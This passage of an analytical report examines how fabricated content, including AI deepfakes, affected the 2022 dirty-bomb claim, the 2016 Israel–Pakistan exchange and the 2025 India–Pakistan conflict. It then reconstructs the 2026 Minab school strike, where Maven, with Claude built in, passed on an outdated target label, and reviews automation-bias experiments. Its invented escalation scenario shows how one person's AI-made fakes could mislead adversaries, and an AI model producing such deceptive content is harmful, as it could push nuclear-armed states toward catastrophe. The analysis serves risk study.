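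Russia's evidence was poor. The Slovenian government recognized one of the photographs published by Russia's foreign ministry as a 2010 picture of smoke detectors from Slovenia's own radioactive-waste agency. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions*, a catalogue of such claims, includes photos with grammatical errors that a native Ukrainian speaker would be unlikely to make. The letter to the Security Council was so inept that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* asks why Moscow had not assigned somebody who could write a plausible one.

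A language model would have fixed the grammar and probably the letter, and an image generator could have replaced the smoke detectors with an image no government would recognize. Better forgeries might have persuaded more of the public, or a government with no intelligence of its own. They would have made less difference to officials in Washington, who were relying on what they knew about Ukraine's nuclear sites.

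### Did the allegation risk a wider war?

Polina Sinovets argues in *At the brink* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) that the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis. In her account, Russian forces were near collapse, Putin's hold on power was at risk, and the invented bomb gave him a pretext for using a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. According to Drollette's *Introduction* to the same issue (2026), Sinovets thinks Putin wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies long enough to get 20,000 to 30,000 troops safely back across the Dnipro.

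Drollette also writes that Putin used "deepfakes" to promote the allegation, which seems to be a loose use of the word. The CSIS chronology mentions no AI-made content, and the known fakes were misused photographs and unsupported claims.

The evidence for Sinovets's reading is mixed. The timing fits, and American officials were alarmed partly because they had intercepted Russian military conversations about nuclear use. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, written for the Institute for the Study of War on the day of Shoigu's calls, Clark (2022) also judged that Russia probably wanted to intimidate NATO and press Ukraine into concessions. But CSIS considers a coercive threat one of the weaker explanations because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces. Putin also said on October 27 that using nuclear weapons in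 Ukraine made no political or military sense. CSIS thinks the evidence fits better with Russia preparing to use a nuclear weapon, or with its leaders sincerely believing the story, though it can't settle the matter.

A show of force might have deterred Russia if it was preparing a nuclear strike, but putting bombers on alert could have confirmed Russian leaders' fears if they were really afraid of a Ukrainian plot. On October 25, President Joe Biden said he didn't know whether Russia was preparing a false-flag attack, meaning one that it would blame on Ukraine. His government kept almost entirely to public statements and private diplomacy, and encouraged India and China to oppose nuclear use. American officials later credited that pressure with helping to deter Putin.

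Russia's allegation against Ukraine was dangerous even to governments that knew it was false, because they still had to work out why Russia was making it, and debunking it didn't help them do that. One possibility was that Russia sincerely believed the allegation. AI could have mattered most in that case, since a convincing forgery planted in Russian intelligence files might have led Moscow to accuse Ukraine in good faith.

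According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026), Russia made a similar claim in February 2026, when one of its intelligence services accused France and Britain of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine. All three countries denied it.

### December 2016: a minister answers an invented threat

In December 2016 an obscure website, AWD News, falsely reported that Israel's defense minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office seven months earlier. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defense ministry replied there that the quotation was entirely fictitious, and Asif then wrote that Pakistan's weapons were only a deterrent.

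Neither country is known to have moved any forces, and the two were not in a crisis. But Asif, a cabinet minister of a nuclear-armed state, had made a public nuclear threat because of a fake web page. He had not checked the name it gave for Israel's defense minister, which a search would have shown was wrong. The forger did not need AI, but a forger today could use it to add a fake video of the actual minister making the threat in a familiar voice, which would take longer to disprove.

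### May 2025: fabrications on both sides of a real war

Asif was defense minister again in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck targets on Pakistani territory. The two countries, each with about 170 or 180 nuclear warheads, exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on May 10.

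False content spread throughout, and some of it went on spreading afterwards. These are some of the best-known items.

| False item | What it was made from | Who repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's military spokesman admits the loss of two jets | A 2024 press conference, altered with AI | Several Indian news outlets |
| Pakistan's army chief is under arrest after a coup | A text message | Indian television channels |
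| India's navy has destroyed the port of Karachi | Invented reports and footage of other events | Indian television channels |
| Pakistani fire hits an Indian jet | A clip from the video game *Arma 3* | The Pakistani government's account on X |
| A British newspaper declares Pakistan's air force "king of the skies" | A forged front page, probably made with AI | Pakistan's foreign minister, in the Senate, after the ceasefire |
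| An Indian strike has caused a radiation leak at a Pakistani nuclear site | Rumor, later with a forged official notice | Social media users; reporters asked officials about it |

The video of the spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, is the clearest case of a deepfake entering the news. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, found that it had about 700,000 views on X before a correction appeared beneath it. Its false claim concerned only two aircraft, which probably made it easier to believe.

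The more extravagant stories needed less technology. According to the Washington Post, the report of a coup began with a WhatsApp message from India's public broadcaster to a journalist, who posted it, and television channels soon announced it as news. The army chief, Asim Munir, had not been arrested and was promoted later that month. The Post also found channels illustrating the war with pictures from Gaza, Sudan and a plane crash in Philadelphia. Competition between channels and a patriotic audience were enough to get these items on air.

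Only the radiation story concerned nuclear weapons directly. On May 10 India struck an air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where many analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear warheads. Social media users claimed that India had hit the storage site and released radiation. On May 12 Indian Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied that India had struck the hills, and the IAEA said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The story spread mostly after the ceasefire. During the fighting, a report that India was destroying Pakistan's warheads could have been very dangerous, because a country that thinks it is losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them.

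Authentic statements by Pakistani officials caused the most serious confusion about nuclear intentions. On the morning of May 10, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Asif then said that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled, so India had to interpret two contradictory official statements.

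No fabricated item is publicly known to have affected a military decision in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, though General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer, estimated that countering false narratives had taken up about 15% of the armed forces' time. Chauhan also called it far-fetched to say that the two countries had come close to nuclear war. American leaders were more worried and began urgent telephone diplomacy on May 9, after receiving what CNN described as alarming intelligence. The intelligence remains secret, so outsiders can't judge whether false reports contributed to it.

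### Lin and Dumbacher on what AI adds

In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, explains how AI could make such crises worse. He considers lies, provocative content, true statements that mislead, and material that merely diverts attention. Language models let more people produce all of these, in enormous volume and with little expertise.

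Lin expects AI-made content to cause harm in three ways. It could shape how the public and leaders perceive a crisis, contaminate the intelligence analysts work from, and confuse the signals nuclear-armed states use to show each other their intentions. In passages reprinted by Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026), Lin adds that the volume of this content also matters, because analysts have to treat each plausible false lead as potentially meaningful, which uses up their time for thinking.

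Lin's three hypothetical scenarios, as listed by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, are a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. The last has a partial precedent in Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise. NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

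This invented example, which is not from Lin's article, illustrates his argument by showing how an exercise of this kind might go wrong today. NATO sends nuclear-capable aircraft to airfields near the Baltic. Videos appear of trucks delivering nuclear bombs to those airfields, along with hundreds of posts from supposed eyewitnesses. Russian analysts look for confirmation and find the same convoy in a dozen accounts and in a doctored commercial satellite photograph. These sources look independent, but one person made them all with a few AI tools.

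Russia then moves some missile launchers out of their bases as a precaution. NATO's satellites correctly detect the move, and NATO raises its own alert. Its secretary general publicly says that the exercise is only an exercise, but a recording is already circulating in which the same voice tells allied leaders that it is cover for an attack. Moscow now sees a real NATO alert and has reason to doubt the reassurance. From then on, accurate intelligence makes the crisis worse, because it shows each side that the other really is preparing.

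The first step is the weakest, because Russia has its own satellites and agents and would probably want to see bombs leaving their storage vaults before it believed the videos. Neither crisis supports a claim as strong as Lin's, which is that synthetic content shapes early assessments "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". In 2022 American officials trusted their own monitoring over Russia's claims, and there is no public record of what Indian and Pakistani leaders believed in 2025.

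In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that in the minutes after a warning, American officials would try to verify it with both secret and public information. They might look at satellite data on known military sites, foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. They then choose what to pass to their superiors and how to present it. A deepfake could therefore enter during the check that is supposed to catch errors. In one of Dumbacher's examples, a president who has just watched a fake video mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

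She argues in her article that AI can already deceive leaders into seeing an attack that isn't there. No such case is known. Two of her examples are a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and a 2023 broadcast in which a fake Putin announced a general mobilization. Zelensky quickly answered with a real video, and Ukraine's army kept fighting. The Kremlin said that hackers had put the Putin message on air. Zelensky and Putin could each expose the fake by appearing in public, but that takes longer than a president has after a missile warning.

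Dumbacher recommends that participants in critical national security calls consider only "verified and unaltered data". The aim is sensible, but software already filters and classifies satellite data before anyone sees it, so officials would have to decide which alterations to allow. The rule would also not cover what participants had seen on their phones before the call.

### Who the content reaches

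How much harm a fabrication can do depends on who sees it. The public sees more fabrications than any other audience but has the least direct influence on nuclear forces. AI has made campaigns aimed at the public harder to notice. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) describes automated accounts that adopt personas and join real conversations, whereas older ones repeated slogans. Public anger can make it harder for a government to back down. In May 2025, Indian broadcasters told viewers that victory was near, but India agreed to a ceasefire less than two days after the wildest of these broadcasts.

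Analysts have training and secret sources, but they also have to read a great deal. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn of a "firehose of information" during a crisis. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) quotes American officials who say the information environment is much less transparent than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse.

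In an experiment with NATO in late 2025, Reality Defender put a fabricated news video into a war game for experienced military planners, alongside accurate reports. The company says the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action in a fictional region because of the video. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* does not give the number of planners or any comparison group. The result is a reason to run a proper trial, but it provides little evidence of how often planners would make this mistake in a real operations room, where they could call someone to check.

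A fabrication that reaches a leader directly bypasses the analysts. Dumbacher notes that President Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and that policymakers may trust what they see over an intelligence assessment. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact officials. In *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait*, Baig asks what would happen if the targets had access to nuclear controls.

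A similar incident happened in November 2008, without AI. During the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan kept its air force on high alert for about a day. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, contacted Mukherjee, who denied making the threat. Nothing suggests that Pakistan readied nuclear weapons, but the incident is stronger evidence than anything from 2022 or 2025 that a false message can lead a nuclear-armed state to put forces on alert.

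### What secret intelligence and hotlines can correct

Secret intelligence is good at checking physical facts. Satellites can show whether a convoy exists, and in 2022 American monitoring left little doubt that the dirty bomb claim was false. Intelligence is much less reliable for judging intentions, a problem Biden faced with Russia that same week. It also protects only governments that have it or trust someone who does. India and Pakistan have fewer satellites than the United States or Russia, and each would hesitate to accept the other's satellite images as proof.

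A crisis hotline is a permanent, protected link between two governments or their militaries. It can confirm who is speaking. Zardari's staff would have exposed the impostor of 2008 if they had called Mukherjee back on a known line. The link between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, carries written messages, so a cloned voice would be useless on it. On May 10, 2025, India and Pakistan agreed on the ceasefire over the line between their directors of military operations.

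But a genuine official can also lie on a secure line. Shoigu spread the dirty-bomb story through direct calls to other defense ministers. Those calls still had some value. Austin could reject the story at once and warn against acting on it, and the next day Gerasimov spoke to his American counterpart, Mark Milley, for the first time since May.

Direct contact also depends on the other side answering. Dumbacher points out that Washington has no hotline with Beijing comparable to the one with Moscow. The two defense ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but China refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Israel and Pakistan have no diplomatic relations, which is partly why their 2016 exchange took place publicly on Twitter.

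People who have learned to expect fakes may also reject real evidence, and officials can exploit this by calling an embarrassing truth a forgery. Legal scholars call the advantage they gain the "liar's dividend". In May 2025 Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets. When CNN asked Asif for proof, he replied that it was all over Indian social media. This was weak support for the claim because social media was full of video-game footage that week. Many Indians dismissed the claim as propaganda. On May 31 Chauhan acknowledged that India had lost some aircraft, but denied that it had lost as many as Pakistan claimed.

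In a nuclear crisis, the real evidence might be a video of an adversary's leader calling off an attack or a photograph of launchers returning to base. Deepfake-detection software can help authenticate such evidence only if both sides trust its results. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) argues for institutional safeguards over digital ones. In practice, this could mean two governments agreeing in advance on who may speak for each of them, which line to use, and how to call back.

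## The Minab school strike of 2026: outdated data and reliance on AI

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The weapons were conventional, but the strike is a documented case of false information passing through an AI-assisted military process to a lethal decision, with people in charge throughout. The false information was an old entry in the Americans' own files, not a deliberate deception like the fabrications of 2022 and 2025.

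The Pentagon has not published its investigation into the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The investigating officer submitted a first version of the full report in April, but O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on November 26 that the findings were still unreleased. President Donald Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike, and in July that it might have been a mistake based on old intelligence. Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

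### A naval base that became a school

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and American intelligence listed it as a military facility. The Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Its pupils included children of Guard officers and children from the town. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that the dividing wall was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website.

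An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and entered a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Bloomberg revealed this in June 2026, in a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the Pentagon that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

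Those later reviews added little if each began from the old label. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Repeated approval by people reading the same record provides little independent confirmation, much like a second sensor that repeats the first one's errors.

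The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. Its more automated successor, MARS, is years late. Congress's auditors said in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, yet it remains the official source for target lists and no-strike lists. No-strike lists name the hospitals, schools and other sites that the military must protect. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

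Updating such records is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there. Before the Iran war, they ran out of time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarizes CNN's finding that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites for later. This order was reasonable for keeping track of locations, since missile launchers move, but the use of a building at a fixed site can also change.

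### From the target list to the strike

The main software used in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, in one display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can use it to list targets of a chosen type, rank them by importance and pick the forces to attack them. Maven also incorporated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times wrote that Claude did not create targets directly but helped to identify points of interest, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

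Bloomberg's fullest account, published in September, ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It cites officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The IRGC's navy was high on the target list of Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

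People then had to approve the result. According to The New Indian Express, which also drew on Bloomberg's reporting, the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. It also reported that confidence that the Minab site was military stayed high from stage to stage.

Several checks could still have stopped the strike. CNN's sources said that the platform used to develop targets displayed alerts when information needed re-verification, but that senior commanders set them aside to move faster. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional process in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. A former intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this before the opening day of a war, but it is unclear whether Centcom ordered it. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to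 one, and it did not review the site. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg couldn't say whether a review by the team would have raised doubts.

A much cruder check might have caught the error. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Speed made the error more likely, but the schedule did not rule out such a check. Searching public maps and websites for five minutes per target would take about 83 hours for 1,000 targets, or roughly a day's work for ten people.

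Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that UN investigators concluded the United States had also relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it properly. If so, a fresh intelligence report was wrong too, and it may have seemed plausible because the file already described the building as military. The mission called the failure to verify reckless rather than merely negligent. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

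February 28 was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were calling parents to collect their children when Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound. Officials told Bloomberg that two missiles struck the school and its grounds, Just Security describes three strikes, and the Associated Press could not establish the number. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN investigators concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. That fits an error in the target file rather than a stray missile.

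Reported death tolls vary. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and estimates the total at 157 to 168. The UN mission counts over 150 dead, about 120 of them children, according to Daily Sabah's *UN investigators find evidence of likely US war crimes in Iran* (2026). Iran's figure is 168, which some outlets report as the total and others as the number of children, with another 14 adults killed. Reading 168 as the total fits better with Airwars' list, which includes 34 adults. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who doubted the toll because every figure came from the Iranian government. Airwars' list of names has since removed much of the basis for that doubt.

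### What people expected Maven to catch

The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, with some expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

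Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign had already told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame, not AI. They said analysts had missed the school or failed to record it properly, and that the mistake predated Maven's use in the war. The New York Times also quoted officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. These accounts agree with Bloomberg's on where the false label came from, but they don't settle whether people checked the label less carefully because they had Maven. The officials from the inquiry are better witnesses on that question, though their evidence is secondhand, and they did not say how many people held the mistaken belief or whether any of those people handled the Minab file.

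Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more images and public information than people can. AI might have caught the error if someone had asked it to look. But 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times gives some reason for caution, since Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Spotting a new wall by comparing two clear photographs is a different task, though, and may well be easier.

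Relying on a system to catch errors it wasn't built to catch is an error of omission, a form of automation bias. People are reassured when they see no flag, even if the system never checked. Suppose, hypothetically, that one target record in ten is out of date and a checking program flags nine out of ten of those. An unflagged record then has about a 1% chance of being out of date, down from 10%. If the program doesn't check for old data, the chance is still 10%. On a list of 1,000 targets, users who mistook the second program for the first would think they had about 10 bad records left when they had 100.

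CNN's account of the ignored alerts points to a different failure, in which the software gave a warning and people overrode it. Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different programs. An officer might also dismiss an alert more readily if colleagues believed that Maven would catch anything serious, although nobody has shown that this happened. Alternatively, the alerts may have been too common to be useful. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a warning about old data would have applied to a large part of the list and would not have made Minab stand out.

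After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people might have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some. This makes the original expectation more reasonable, at least for the errors the feature covers. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

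### The cost of disconnected databases

By the day of the strike, the correct information had been in an American government computer for about seven years. At least two systems that analysts use to annotate images are not connected to the targeting database, so a correction entered in one of them reaches the people choosing targets only if someone passes it on. According to the Pentagon's own targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the military has never found a single system that works everywhere targeting happens.

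Militaries keep systems apart to limit what a spy can read and how far an intruder can get, though here the separation also reflects decades of buying software piecemeal. But a barrier that keeps out false data will also keep out corrections unless someone provides a route for them. The file stayed wrong because the analyst's remark did not reach it, and people trusted it because it was in the official database.

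Secrecy caused a similar problem after the strike. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although this information might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes to avoid mistakes. Leaders also did not order the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

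Some targeting experts want to link the databases and have AI compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps, flagging discrepancies for a person to examine. In June the Pentagon announced a similar project. Such a check would probably have caught the Minab error. But an enemy who knew about it could label real bases as schools on public maps, so the software should prompt an investigation rather than remove a target by itself.

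### How nuclear warning differs

Missile warning has some clear advantages over the way targets were chosen in Iran. A warning team that suspects an attack can give that one event its full attention, while Centcom's staff had to assess more than 1,000 sites in days. The warning team also has a better check in dual phenomenology, the use of two different types of sensor to confirm an attack. The case for striking Minab rested largely on an old description.

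Warning crews also have more practice in doubting what they see, because nearly all their alarms are false. Targeting staff work from lists on which most entries are presumably genuine, so they have less reason to doubt any one entry. A very good AI filter would put warning crews in a similar position, because nearly everything left on their screens would be real.

A nuclear warning team's main disadvantage is its lack of time. People had years to correct the Minab file, and the administration chose to hurry at the end, since it could have postponed the strike or dropped any target it hadn't checked. Blair's timeline gives a warning team about three minutes, which is too short to review old records, so any outdated information in the software will affect the assessment. For example, a library of missile heat signatures might lack a new model, or a list of launch sites might omit a new space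 center. The officers would also have no time to find out whether the software checks for such gaps or whether they have only assumed it does.

An older American mistake in the region comes closer to these conditions. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew, who had no AI. Faster data-sorting software might have helped such a crew if its information was correct and the crew knew what the software had not checked.

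Nuclear planning may depend on the same records. The Pentagon's doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for all target lists. Read literally, that would include the targets in a president's prepared nuclear options. Bloomberg's reports don't discuss nuclear plans, and nuclear targets may well get closer attention than a minor naval base. Still, a president with a few minutes to choose an option could not check what now stood at each set of coordinates.

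Lewis told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, because a military that does not assess its operations cannot learn from its mistakes. A nuclear war would leave little chance to do this, so militaries have to learn mostly from false alarms and from conventional errors such as Minab. The Senate published its inquiry into the false alarms of June 1980 within the year.

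## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice from AI

Accounts of the Minab strike do not establish how much over-reliance on AI contributed to it. Experiments can measure such reliance because the researchers know in advance when the machine's advice will be wrong. Researchers look for automation bias and for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct machine advice. In nuclear warning, for example, officers could see an alarming track and reject the software's correct conclusion that it is a satellite launch.

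### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten harder rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer and only part of the aircraft visible.

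In nearly nine rounds out of ten, participants then got a second opinion and could keep or change their answer. The researchers told participants that the opinion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers actually decided at random whether each opinion would be right, so the adviser described as well tested was wrong about as often as the other one.

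Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice, and more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. A human analyst swayed them more often than an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but less often when it was described as still in testing.

The curve in the paper's title relates people's knowledge and experience of AI to how often they changed their answers after its advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. In the raw data, the peak is close to the average score,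 which was low. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions correctly.

This curve measures reliance rather than bias in the strict sense, because it counts every change of answer after AI advice, including changes from wrong to right. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers, but that doesn't prove they were the easiest to mislead. A smaller result in the paper's appendix is more relevant. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their knowledge of AI increased.

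The task was also hard. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias only from responses to AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

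The paper reports the results with two different denominators, which are easy to confuse.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between participants | 8.3% | 18.2% |

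The percentages in the last row are about twice those in the first because the advice was wrong about half the time. The last row better shows how often wrong advice misleads people. It misled the cadets in about one trial in twelve and the civilians in almost one in five.

The middle row may not support the conclusion Kahn and colleagues draw from it, that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what one would get by counting every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already given the answer the AI recommended. A cadet who kept a correct answer when the AI recommended the same one did not reject any advice. Since cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, such cases could well account for most of the 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues also warn that this measure can't separate distrust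 of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The same problem makes the bias look smaller than it was. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The civilians got 52% of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well in the counted rounds, wrong advice overturned about a third of their correct answers and about one in nine of the cadets' correct answers. These estimates are rough because the counted rounds were harder than practice, but they make the cadets' advantage larger.

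The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped, and some of their evidence supports this. The cadets knew more about AI and were more skeptical of it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, a distinction that made almost no difference to the civilians. Yet in the statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being in the West Point group did predict it, which could reflect training, the kind of person who applies to West Point, or the date of the survey.

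The timing may matter a good deal, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many students had spent more than two years learning from chatbots that AI can be confidently wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not undermine the comparison, because identifying aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge and most people still know little about AI. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where modest differences in knowledge changed how much people relied on the machine. Surveying a new sample of civilians would settle the question fairly cheaply.

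The cadets were also students, mostly about 22 years old, taking a twelve-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers. Their result rests on 20 instances of following bad advice and provides no evidence about errors of omission, the kind officials described at Minab.

Every participant also answered before receiving the machine's advice, whereas officers in a warning center usually start from the software's classification, as Petrov did in 1983. Answering first probably makes it easier to resist bad advice, so the experiment may underestimate how often officers would go along with an error. Asking them to record their own judgment first would be a sensible precaution, if they had raw data to judge and time to do it.

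### Two air-defense disasters

Air-defense crews have made both kinds of error in combat. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot system with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, can help identify them, and can fire on a threat by themselves unless a person intervenes. But the two services taught their crews to use this automation very differently.

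During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, faulted the system's operating philosophy, displays and software as well as human decisions. Critics of the training said it consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

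In some of the Patriot incidents, the system misidentified a track but was not in fully automatic mode, so the decision to fire formally rested with a human operator. The operator had little training in how to question the system's identification and confirmed the engagement.

In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, which would have been consistent with an attack. The crew expected an attack and misread the data as showing one. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

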